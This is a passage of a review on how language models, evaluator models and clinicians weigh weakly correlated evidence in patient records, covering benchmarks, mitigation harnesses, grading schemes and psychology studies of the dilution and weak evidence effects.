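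When the misleading finding came early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than the weak version did, and reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more. Part of this difference is appropriate, since a model should respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. But even after all the original findings had arrived, including the decisive one, the probability of the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version. When the misleading finding came after the decisive one, the strong version lowered the share of cases in which the model ranked the correct diagnosis first by 3.9 to 17.9 points more than the weak version did.

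These figures compare strong findings with weak ones, so they don't measure the effect of a weak finding alone. The models could tell the two apart to some degree but still failed to discount a misleading finding once better evidence had settled the case. They had all the earlier findings in the prompt at that point, so having the full record would not by itself prevent this error.

#### Asking what separates one diagnosis from another

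To reduce these errors, Feng and colleagues built EVD-Harness, a program that controls when a model may answer. It first retrieves notes, prepared from other case reports, on which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. When the model proposes a diagnosis, the program calls the same model again to quote the findings and explain why they favour that diagnosis over its rivals. The program checks that the quotations match the record word for word, and makes the model wait if the support is inadequate.

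Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points in the five models tested. After a strong misleading finding, the share of cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the wrong diagnosis that the finding supported fell from 66.4% to 15.5%.

A smaller test on 200 cases suggests why this worked. With ordinary reference pages chosen by keyword, Qwen3.8-27B reached 67.0% accuracy. When the program used the same pages to list which findings the candidate diagnoses shared and which separated them, accuracy rose to 72.0%. The other four models also improved, by 4 to 6 points. So models may misjudge a finding partly because nothing in the prompt leads them to weigh it against a comparison diagnosis, which the Boston prompts did not mention.

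Only McInerney and colleagues directly counted weakly correlated evidence under two methods, and better ranking made weak items less common. Their result, MedEVM and the audit together make poor weighing of evidence the best-supported explanation for weak links, though the support is still indirect for current models.

### Irrelevant sentences and repeated facts

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) found that many models fail even with text that has nothing to do with the patient, so the difficulty with weak links may not be only a matter of fine judgement. Its benchmark, MedDistractQA, adds one irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some of the sentences use a medical term in a joke or a figure of speech, and others give a medical detail about someone else. In one question, a man who smells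 of alcohol and slurs his speech is found on the floor. When the added sentence mentioned that his aunt's friend carries sweets because of low blood sugar, GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause instead of alcohol.

Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Proprietary models lost 3.7% to 3.8% on average, while general open-weight models lost nearly 11%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Adding passages from a respected medical textbook also lowered the accuracy of most models, by up to 10.3%, so even sound text related to the question can distract them.

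In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made a harder version of MedQA called MedQA-TD. A language model wrote eight sentences hinting at each wrong answer to a question, and the researchers kept the sentence that pushed the same model most strongly toward a wrong answer. Nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 points. Because the researchers chose the sentences for their power to mislead, these losses are a worst case rather than an estimate for ordinary notes.

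They also examined the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Among questions where the added sentence had turned a right answer into a wrong one, that sentence's hidden state matched the rest of the case worst 78% to 93% of the time. Chance would give about 15%. The hidden states therefore contained information that could have identified the irrelevant sentence, but the model still gave the answer that the sentence hinted at. In one example, a remark about a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers appears in the written reasoning first as a red herring and then as a clue to the diagnosis.

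EXCISE uses this mismatch. It finds the sentence that most influences the answer and blocks the model's access to it only if the sentence fits the case badly. This recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points in three models but lost 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions with no added sentence. EXCISE would probably do little about weakly correlated evidence, because such evidence can fit the case well, as a shunt does in the history of a patient with headaches.

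#### Why the intensive-care results look different

Zeng and Zhang found that Qwen3-8B barely changed its estimates of a patient's risk in response to uninformative text. In 4,545 comparisons, they gave the model its previous estimate along with new text. When the text reported that there were no new measurements, the estimate did not change. When the text repeated the old measurements, the estimate moved by an average of 0.74 points and stayed the same in 97% of cases.

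Qwen3-8B was also among the models that did badly elsewhere, losing 29.7 points on MedQA-TD. In a side experiment with MedEVM, Feng and colleagues compared the model's next response after a repeated finding with its response after an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on sunny weather. Neither contained anything new, but the responses differed in 34.4% of comparisons. So the contrast must come mainly from the tasks, not the choice of model.

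In the intensive-care study, the neutral text stated that there was nothing new, and the prompt contained an earlier estimate that the model could keep. The sentences in MedDistractQA and MedQA-TD had no such label, and each hinted at one of the wrong answers. The form of the answer also matters, because a slight shift in preference can change which diagnosis comes first but hardly changes a percentage estimate. Some of the instability in MedEVM was unrelated to evidence, since reassigning the letters in front of the ten diagnoses changed the outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases, depending on the model.

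Reasoning mode raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedQA-TD from 33.7% to 57.0%, but did nothing to stop it from answering too early in MedEVM. MedQA-TD questions present all the facts at once and require an answer, so the model never has to judge whether it has enough information.

Searching a record resembles the exam questions in one respect, because notes don't label which lines are uninformative and any finding can be read as support for the query diagnosis. But weakly correlated evidence is about the patient and carries a little information, unlike a joke or a remark about a relative's pet. The closest example in the intensive-care study was a slight worsening, in which the patient took four more breaths a minute, had 2 points less oxygen saturation and needed one more litre of oxygen a minute. This raised the model's estimated risk by 16.4 points on average, compared with 45.2 points for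 a severe worsening, so the model did distinguish small changes from large ones. It is hard to say whether 16.4 points was too much, because the model's estimates were barely better than chance at separating patients who later needed a ventilator from those who did not.

### Which models the results cover

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines and examine from the inside.

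| Study | Models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and colleagues, prompt experiments | Flan-T5 XXL, Mistral-Instruct | none |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | general and medical models available by early 2025 | GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others |
| Liao and colleagues | five, with 4 to 8 billion parameters | none |
| Feng and colleagues | nine in the main experiments, five with EVD-Harness | Claude Opus 4.8, with EVD-Harness only |
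| Zeng and Zhang | eight, but only Qwen3-8B in the controlled tests | none |
| Hong and colleagues | nine, with 8 to 27 billion parameters | none |

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is the most recent proprietary model in these tests, and it is no longer at the frontier. Without EVD-Harness, it gave the correct diagnosis in 34.2% of the MedEVM cases, mainly because it gave no diagnosis in 59.8%. When it did answer, it was right about 85% of the time. With the harness, it was right in 85.3% of all cases.

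Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong diagnosis in 27.4% of cases after a strong misleading finding, the lowest rate of the five models. Its caution might make it less likely to offer a weak link, but MedEVM let it wait for more evidence at every step, while a clinician who asks why a patient is at risk of low pressure in the skull doesn't give it the option to wait.

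## How people and models grade weak evidence

The Boston radiologists spent about nine hours grading evidence for only 16 pairs of patients and diagnoses in the first version of the paper. Few teams could repeat that for every new model or prompt, so researchers often use an *evaluator model*, a language model that grades the evidence another model has found. An evaluator model can identify weakly correlated evidence only if its prompt includes a question about how strong a link is, and the Boston prompts did not include one.

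### Automatic grading in three steps

Ahsan and colleagues used Mistral-Instruct as their evaluator model. The program has the model extract each risk factor or sign from the surfaced evidence, check whether it is in the patient's note, and then judge whether it is a valid risk factor for or sign of the query diagnosis. For the patient with suspected intracranial hypotension, the evaluator should extract the shunt, find it in the note and confirm that a shunt is a risk factor for low pressure.

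Extraction helps with items that combine good and bad reasons. In the "partially useful" item for chemoradiation necrosis, the evaluator can accept the two cancer treatments and reject the seizures and brain abscess. But extraction also separates findings that are much stronger together. Recent brain surgery and anticoagulants received the highest grade as a pair, but a separate "yes" for each does not show how strong the pair is.

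For the second step, a program could compare embeddings instead of prompting a model, but the team saw that a filter based on similarity would have rejected a true statement as hallucinated. The statement "The patient has had multiple heart surgeries" summarised a sentence that listed a bypass and a valve replacement in abbreviations, and the embeddings of the two were not very similar.

The third question is whether a shunt is a risk factor for low pressure in general, not for a particular patient, so the answer is the same for a patient whose headaches ease on lying down and for one whose shunt is blocked. Similarly, a history of several heart operations would count as a risk factor for haemorrhage even if the medication list contained no anticoagulant. The question also includes no other diagnosis for comparison, so pituitary failure would count as a sign of craniopharyngioma.

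The evaluator therefore tests for an association in a population, while the radiologists were asked about a particular patient. It can reject a weak link only if the model classifies the link as invalid for everyone. It might reject a motorcycle accident as evidence for pneumocephalus, because textbooks list head injury as the risk factor and seldom mention motorcycles. That rejection would depend on how the evidence was worded, and a different evaluator might accept the accident. To grade strength, the last prompt would need to include the patient's record and the alternative diagnosis, and allow answers between yes and no.

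### Lenient and strict grading

The team had to reduce the radiologists' grades to "relevant" or "not relevant" before comparing them with the evaluator's. *Lenient grading* counts weakly correlated evidence as relevant, and *strict grading* counts it as not relevant. The table applies both rules to ten invented items, in roughly the proportions that Flan-T5 produced. The last column shows which items a hypothetical evaluator model accepts.

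| Radiologists' grade | Items | Relevant, lenient | Relevant, strict | Accepted by evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful or very useful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weakly correlated | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not useful | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hallucinated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The search's precision, the share of surfaced items that are relevant, is 70% under lenient grading and 50% under strict grading. The radiologists' actual grades produce a similar gap. In the MIMIC-III records, Flan-T5's precision was 64.5% under the lenient rule and 41.5% under the strict one, while CBERT's was 55.6% and 34.4%. Flan-T5 scored higher under both rules at both hospitals, so the choice of rule affects how good each program looks more than which of the two ranks higher.

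The rule also affects how accurate the evaluator appears. Ahsan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted items that the radiologists considered relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the evaluator accepted. In the example, the evaluator accepts every relevant item, so recall is 100% under either grading rule. Precision is 7/8 under lenient grading and 5/8 under strict grading, so F1 falls from 93% to 77% even though the evaluator's answers are the same.

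The team also calculated the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the radiologists'. These are the results under lenient grading:

| Program that found the evidence | F1, MIMIC-III | Correlation, MIMIC-III | F1, Brigham | Correlation, Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 81.4% | 0.92 | 77.5% | 0.34 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.6% | 0.79 | 74.2% | 0.38 |
| CBERT | 55.0% | 0.41 | 63.9% | 0.68 |

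Under strict grading, F1 fell for all three programs at both hospitals. For Mistral-Instruct on MIMIC-III, it fell by 15.3 points to 66.1%, and the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.77. An evaluator that accepts weak links because they are valid in general would produce this pattern.

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. An evaluator that accepted all ten items in the example would score 82% under lenient grading and 67% under strict grading, almost the same as the real figures for Mistral-Instruct. The radiologists judged 47.7% of Mistral-Instruct's evidence from MIMIC-III useful, so an evaluator that accepted all of it would have scored about 65% under strict grading, though the exact figure depends on how the team counted "partially useful" items. The high correlation on MIMIC-III suggests that the evaluator did more than accept everything. The evidence for this is much weaker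 at the Brigham, where the correlation was only 0.34.

Correlation rose under strict grading only for CBERT's evidence from MIMIC-III, by 18.7 points, from 0.41 to about 0.60. CBERT returns whole passages. The evaluator may have found no valid risk factor in many of the weak ones, so its answers may already have been closer to the strict rule. F1 fell for the same evidence, but it tends to fall whenever fewer items count as relevant. The rise in correlation may also be due to chance, since each hospital contributed only eight patient-diagnosis pairs.

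Mistral-Instruct also graded its own output in one of the three comparisons. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites research showing that evaluator models may favour their own answers. The Boston scores are not enough to determine whether this happened. F1 was highest for Mistral-Instruct's own evidence, but that evidence also contained the largest share of useful items, which raises F1 for any evaluator that accepts most items.

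### What confidence scores can filter

A program could also drop evidence when the model that produced it has low confidence. Ahsan and colleagues tried two measures of confidence. The first was the probability the model assigned to its own output, adjusted for length. For the second, they had Flan-T5 answer the same prompt 20 times with some randomness, then averaged the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers.

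The answers tended to repeat one another when the evidence was real, but varied widely when the model was hallucinating. For one note with real evidence, they repeatedly mentioned calcified blood vessels in the upper left of the abdomen. One set of hallucinated answers included heart disease, a heart murmur, a clot in the lung and the fact that the patient did not smoke.

Both measures separated hallucinated evidence from the rest with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen real item has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team suggested withholding evidence when its confidence score is low.

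The first version of the paper also reports that both measures correlated with the radiologists' grades of usefulness. It gives no AUC for separating weakly correlated from useful evidence, so readers cannot tell how many weak items a cut-off would remove or how many useful ones it would remove with them.

The separation will probably be poor, because the similarity measure captures whether the model keeps finding the same thing in the note, and a shunt is easy to find every time. McInerney and colleagues' later study also suggests this, since clinicians got fewer useful items when evidence was ranked by the model's confidence than when it was ranked by its effect on predicted risk.

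Filtering out only hallucinations would make weak evidence a larger share of what the clinician reads. Removing every hallucinated item from Flan-T5's MIMIC-III results, for example, would have raised the weakly correlated share from 23.0% to 25.2%.

### Grading schemes since the Boston study

#### Essential and supplementary sentences

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, a competition in which research teams build programs for the same problem. Thirty teams made 76 submissions in 2025. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the task's data, which pair patients' questions about a hospital stay with clinical notes and answers written by clinicians. Annotators labelled each sentence of the notes as essential, supplementary or irrelevant to the question. The strict score counts only essential sentences as correct,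 while the lenient score also counts supplementary ones.

The middle label, "supplementary", covers true but minor findings, though it is not exactly a label for weak evidence. The prompt printed in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) defines supplementary information as "useful but non-essential". A sentence might be non-essential because its link to the question is loose, which makes it weak evidence, or because another sentence already provides the same fact, which makes it redundant.

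The choice of rule made little difference to the scores. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) reports an F1 of 52.1% under the strict rule and 53.5% under the lenient one. The organisers' program scored 33.6% and 34.6%. Calculating back from the precision and recall of both programs gives only about one supplementary sentence for every 17 essential ones in the test set. Because the annotators labelled so few sentences as supplementary, the small gap between strict and lenient scores does not show that the programs avoid weak evidence.

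A middle label can also disappear in training. Kovács and colleagues merged essential and supplementary sentences into one class when they trained their smaller model, in effect teaching it the lenient rule that both count as relevant. That model found 91% of the relevant sentences in the development data, but only 46% of the sentences it selected were relevant.

*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers asked for the minimal set of sentences that supports an answer and scored it strictly. Under this scoring, a program loses as much for including a loosely related sentence as for including an irrelevant one.

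#### The physician audit in EviDx

The *EviDx* audit had no middle grade. Zeng and colleagues had three physicians each review 515 of GPT-5.2's passages from 100 cases. The physicians rated a passage both relevant and useful for diagnosis in 91.8% of 1,545 judgements, and 98.4% of the passages passed by majority vote.

The physicians disagreed more often than the majority vote shows. In 126 judgements, a physician did not rate the passage both relevant and useful. Only eight passages failed the vote, and they account for at most 24 of those judgements. The remaining judgements, at least 102, must be single dissents, each on a different passage. So for about one passage in five, one physician had doubts that the final figure doesn't reflect. Split votes are to be expected with weakly correlated evidence, although the published results do not give the reasons for them.

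GPT-5.2 also labelled each passage by its role, as inclusion, exclusion or differentiation. These labels describe what a finding is used for, not how strong it is. In a case of Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the wall of the small intestine, the model labelled as "inclusion" both a pouch that doctors had seen while examining the bowel and anaemia with traces of blood in the stool. The pouch is almost enough to confirm the diagnosis, while bleeding and anaemia have many other causes.

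#### A rubric for clinical reasoning

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), first released in September, offers a more detailed scheme. Raters score a model's written response from 1 to 5 in seven areas, using criteria that clinicians have prepared for the case. For weak evidence, they mainly assess what the response concludes from it.

Suppose a response lists a patient's shunt and concludes that the patient has low pressure in the skull. It would score well on factual accuracy, because the shunt is in the notes, but badly on validity of reasoning, because the conclusion does not follow. A response that mentioned the shunt and added that most shunts do not over-drain could score well on both. When the task calls for a comparison, the top validity score also requires an explanation of why the evidence favours one interpretation over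 another. Raters could mark a response down for efficiency if it filled a page with loosely related history.

One part of the rubric directly addresses the strength of evidence by assessing whether a model changes its view of a diagnosis in proportion to new evidence, accounts for base rates, and avoids counting related findings twice. A model that substantially overreacts to a finding gets 2 out of 5. This part comes close to testing whether the model has used the right likelihood ratio, but raters may score it only when the case reveals information in stages or otherwise makes a change of view observable. For a single search that returns a list of findings, they would mark it "not applicable".

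Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric. They think evaluator models could plausibly score accuracy, reasoning and diagnosis at scale, after checks against human ratings. Their list of areas that models could score omits uncertainty, which contains the score for weighing evidence.

#### Summaries for radiologists

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Boston setting. Six language models summarised the records of 30 Moscow patients for a radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan. Eighteen radiologists in groups of three graded the 180 summaries by consensus, and six evaluator models also graded them.

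The criteria included relevance and redundancy, each scored from 1 to 5 for the summary as a whole. A weak finding might lower the redundancy score slightly, but nobody could tell from the score which finding was responsible, or whether it was weak or unrelated to the scan.

The radiologists also disagreed about what belonged in a summary. Those who mostly saw cancer patients wanted the types and number of treatment cycles, which a radiologist reading screening scans would consider superfluous. Only some wanted a list of medications. Evidence that one group of specialists grades as "weak" may therefore get a different grade from another group, even when both understand the medicine equally well.

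Of these schemes, only the 2025 ArchEHR-QA labels have a grade for a finding that is relevant but minor. Jiang and colleagues' rubric can give a model credit for treating a weak finding as weak, which the ArchEHR-QA labels can't do. The other two schemes can only label a true but weak finding relevant or irrelevant, or include it in an overall score without grading it separately.

### How reliable evaluator models are

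In the Moscow study, evaluator models agreed with radiologists more on relevance than on redundancy. Borisov and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale, W was 0.61 to 0.76 for relevance and 0.45 to 0.64 for redundancy. For hallucinations, which the evaluators graded yes or no, W was 0.37 to 0.55.

When W compares only two sets of ratings, here the evaluator's and the radiologists' consensus, a value of 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated. A W of 0.76 therefore corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.5, and the scores for redundancy are not far from chance. Tied grades can lower W, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. Even so, these models were worse at deciding what a radiologist could do without than at judging whether a summary was broadly on topic, and the first task is closer to recognising weak evidence.

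A more detailed scale did not solve this. One evaluator gave the same summary 6 out of 7 for completeness and then 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults both times. For all six models, describing only the two ends of the scale in the prompt worked at least as well overall as describing every point. This suggests that defining a "weak correlation" grade in the prompt may not be enough to make it work.

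Evaluator models may also fail to use a middle category. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated emergency patients who press for inappropriate care. Two clinicians and a panel of three evaluator models labelled 95 conversations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.96. But the clinicians labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, and the panel never used that label. If an evaluator graded evidence the same way, it could agree closely with radiologists on useful and irrelevant findings but miss every weak one.

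Agreement is much higher when the question is specific. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators score 3,864 items from detailed checklists, and they agreed on 95.4%. Agreement was lowest, at 91% to 94%, on items about integrating the patient's context, which grading a weak finding also requires. The study doesn't correct for chance, and two raters who pass most items will often agree even if their judgement is poor. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians' scores for whole clinical notes correlated with an evaluator model's at 0.66 to 0.86 on one of the two datasets. Evaluator models can therefore be good enough to compare programs on average but still be unreliable about a single finding.

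The result also depends on which clinicians serve as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an evaluator that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Experts are most likely to disagree on borderline findings, so accepting a match with any one expert will make an evaluator look best on the cases where its judgement is hardest to verify.

Using several evaluators does not remove a bias they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four evaluator models judged whether responses expressed appropriate uncertainty. On 50 sampled items, all four were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and three were more permissive than the clinicians' consensus. Evaluators with the same tendency would rate weak evidence as useful, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

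*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews such findings and recommends validating an evaluator model against physicians separately for each criterion. For weakly correlated evidence, this would mean giving clinicians and the evaluator the same patient record and comparison diagnosis, then reporting how often they agree on the weak items alone. None of the studies described here has done so. An evaluator could score well overall and still fail on every weak item, since only about a fifth of Flan-T5's evidence was weakly correlated.

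## How weak evidence affects clinicians' judgment

A radiologist who reads that a patient has a shunt might suspect low pressure in the skull more, less or just as much as before. No published experiment appears to have measured how weakly correlated evidence from a language model affects clinicians' diagnoses. The closest results come from psychology experiments with laypeople, studies of doctors working through written cases, and recent trials in which doctors saw a model's answers. The results differ in both the direction and the size of the effect.

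### Weak evidence that lowers belief

If two findings both support a diagnosis and neither makes the other redundant, a clinician should be more confident after reading both than after reading one. But people often become less confident when weak or uninformative evidence is added to strong evidence, which is called the *dilution effect*.

*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early demonstration by the psychologist Shanteau. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the chance that the beads came from the mostly white box. The last column assumes that both boxes were equally likely at the start.

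| Beads drawn so far | Average estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

A pair of one white and one red bead is equally likely to come from either box, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the participants' estimates. The participants were already too cautious after the first two beads, and the uninformative pairs made them more cautious.

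Hotaling and colleagues think that people in such tasks average the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose one finding has a likelihood ratio of 10 and an unrelated finding has a ratio of 1.5. Together they have a ratio of 15, but a reader who averages them will arrive at a ratio between 1.5 and 10. A radiologist who has read about a patient's recent brain surgery and anticoagulants might therefore become less sure of a haemorrhage after reading that the patient also had heart operations years ago.

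Hotaling and colleagues also asked 19 students to assign pictures of faces to one of two families. The top and bottom halves of each face resembled a family weakly, moderately or strongly. The students showed more dilution when the two halves were separated than when they formed a normal face. The researchers expected this because people take in a whole face automatically but have to combine separate pieces deliberately. Findings listed from different notes are more like the separated halves, although sorting faces is very different from diagnosis.

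A weak reason to believe a claim can also lower belief in it when it is the only evidence. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the *weak evidence effect*, and Brown University (2011) describes their five experiments. In one, participants estimated how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, even though a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour.

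The effect persisted when money was at stake. In two of the experiments, participants could take $10 or bet on a predicted event and receive $30 if it happened. Those who read that a refrigerator had lost power for 30 minutes were less willing to bet that the milk inside would spoil by a certain date. Scharfenberg (2011) describes another test in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, in which 98 people answered a question about the 2010 midterm elections and only some read that a Republican candidate had won a newspaper's endorsement.

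Sloman attributes this to people thinking about the cause they are shown and neglecting others. Someone who has read about a small tax credit asks whether $250 would persuade many drivers, while someone who has read nothing may think of a better reason, such as fuel prices. A clinician who sees only a motorcycle accident might consider how seldom accidents put air in the skull and forget that surgery and lumbar punctures can also do so. But Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly, so the result may apply better to an emergency physician glancing at a screen than to a radiologist who has time to read the notes.

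### What a clinician expects the program to find

Losing confidence in a claim after seeing weak evidence for it is sometimes reasonable. If a prosecutor calls a witness who saw only a man of the right height, the jury may conclude that the prosecutor has nothing better. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this explanation with 723 laypeople and a game about five hidden sticks. One contestant wanted to convince a judge that the sticks averaged more than 5 inches, and the other that they averaged less. Each could show the judge one stick.

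Participants predicted which stick each contestant would choose, then played the judge. Weak evidence was a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for long sticks, or a 4-inch stick from the one arguing for short sticks. About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. For them, weak evidence backfired, and their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest averaged 50.1, so the weak stick hardly affected them. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations but did not manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

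By this account, a clinician's response to a lone weak finding should depend on how thorough they think the search was. Suppose the base rate of a diagnosis is 30%, and the notes contain a strong sign of it for 60% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A program returns only a weak finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Taken alone, the finding raises the probability to 39%. But if the program never misses a strong sign, its absence from the list is evidence against the diagnosis, and the probability falls to 22%. If the program misses 30% of strong signs, the probability is about 29%, almost where it started. (The calculation assumes that the weak finding and the strong sign are unrelated.)

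Flan-T5 missed 30% of the relevant notes in the Boston study, so a clinician using it would have had little reason to be encouraged or discouraged by a short list of weak findings. But clinicians seldom know a program's miss rate, and they may interpret the same list in opposite ways.

### Looking at one diagnosis at a time

*Pseudodiagnosticity* is the tendency to seek and trust information about one hypothesis without asking how well it fits other hypotheses. Kern and Doherty studied this tendency in 1982 using a medical diagnosis task. They suggested that people have difficulty judging one symptom against several diagnoses at once, and that teachers could demonstrate the error to medical students.

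For example, suppose a doctor knows that 60% of patients with a craniopharyngioma develop pituitary failure. The doctor can look up one more figure, either how often pituitary adenomas cause pituitary failure or how often craniopharyngiomas impair vision. Only the first figure completes a likelihood ratio, which the doctor needs to tell whether pituitary failure favours one tumour over the other. The second is tempting because it adds information about the suspected tumour.

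The Boston prompts name only the query diagnosis, which builds this one-sided comparison into the search. A list of supporting findings can mislead even if every item is accurate and the reader weighs each one correctly. Suppose a record contains three unrelated findings that each multiply the odds of a diagnosis by 1.5, and three others that each divide them by 1.5. Together, the six findings leave a probability of 30% unchanged. A reader who sees only the three supporting findings, and takes them as a fair sample of the record, will arrive at 59%.

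A clinician who knows that the program looks only for supporting evidence can discount what it lists, but it isn't obvious by how much. Almost any patient with a long history will have something in their record that supports the query diagnosis. Because the clinician chose that diagnosis, the list also seems to confirm an idea they already had.

#### Physicians' ratings of uninformative findings

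*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) came close to measuring how doctors treat weak findings. Family physicians in England read short written cases online. In the second of three experiments, 248 physicians gave initial diagnoses for two patients, one with chest pain and one with constipation. They could then request up to seven further facts, such as a normal resting heart tracing or the absence of blood in the stool. The researchers had chosen these facts to have almost no diagnostic value.

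The physicians rated how strongly each fact supported their own diagnosis, from 0 (no support) to 10 (strong support). The average was 5.46. For the second of the two cases, they also saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses before requesting any facts. The average rose to 5.82, although the researchers had expected the list to make the physicians more sceptical. After adjustment for other factors, the difference was 0.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.66). Practice or fatigue could have contributed, because the list always came with the second case.

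The physicians' own certainty mattered more. Each extra point of confidence in the initial diagnosis, also on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about half a point more perceived support. This is consistent with doctors reading uninformative findings as confirmation. However, the facts were not perfectly neutral. In the constipation case without a list, physicians rated the facts' support for the diagnosis at 7.29 when the case suggested irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 when it suggested bowel cancer. Some of that gap reflects sound reasoning, since the absence of blood in the stool counts slightly against cancer.

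Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians had used the list to validate their first idea, because the list usually included their own diagnosis. In a third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and recruited new physicians. Of the physicians whose diagnosis was missing, 18.9% changed their minds after seeing the extra facts, compared with 9.4% of those who had seen their diagnosis listed. But 18.0% changed their minds with no list, and this rate did not differ significantly from the rate with either list in the analyses the researchers reported. The ratings of the facts also did not differ significantly between the two lists.

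The first experiment, with 194 physicians, also found no significant overall effect of suggestions on certainty or on changes of diagnosis. The researchers conclude that early suggestions had no clear and consistent effect, although earlier studies with richer cases had found that such suggestions improved accuracy. There is therefore at best suggestive evidence that a listed diagnosis makes doctors less open to alternatives. If the effect is real, designers of record search should be concerned, because the diagnosis a clinician searches for is always one they have already thought of.

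### Doctors' estimates of probability

A clinician who weighs a finding correctly will still reach the wrong probability if they start from the wrong base rate. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six written cases for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024). The physicians estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In every case, their typical estimates were above the range the researchers had derived from guidelines.

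The table shows five of the cases. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios implied by the probabilities. The physicians' ratios are approximate because they come from median estimates.

| Disease and positive test | Physicians, before and after | Reference, before and after | Physicians' ratio | Reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 10%, 50% | 0.2–0.3%, 2.5–8.7% | 9 | 9 to 48 |
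| Cervical cancer, smear | 5%, 50% | 0.01%, 0.14% | 19 | 14 |
| Bowel cancer, blood in stool | 5%, 40% | 0.06%, 0.74% | 13 | 12 |
| COVID-19, PCR test | 80%, 99% | 45–56%, 95.4% | 25 | 16 to 25 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 20%, 85% | 5%, 6.2% | 23 | 1.3 |

In the cancer cases, the physicians gave a positive test roughly the right weight, or even slightly too little, but they started from probabilities that were dozens or hundreds of times too high. Ataç and colleagues also link the overestimates to inflated starting probabilities. In the pneumonia case, however, the physicians treated the X-ray as strong evidence when, according to the reference figures, it was weak. But a ratio of 1.3 seems implausibly low for an X-ray that shows pneumonia, so the reference figures may be wrong.

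Another question gave both the prevalence of a hypothetical disease and the accuracy of the test. The correct probability of disease after a positive result was 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Ataç and colleagues acknowledge that technical terms may have confused some physicians. Still, the result suggests that giving clinicians the base rate is not enough to make them use it.

A list of supporting findings usually contains no base rate, so it can't correct a clinician who starts with the wrong one. If the true base rate is 5%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should leave a clinician at about 7%. A clinician who starts at 20% will arrive at about 27%. That clinician's estimate was already 15 points too high before the finding, which adds only 5 points to the error.

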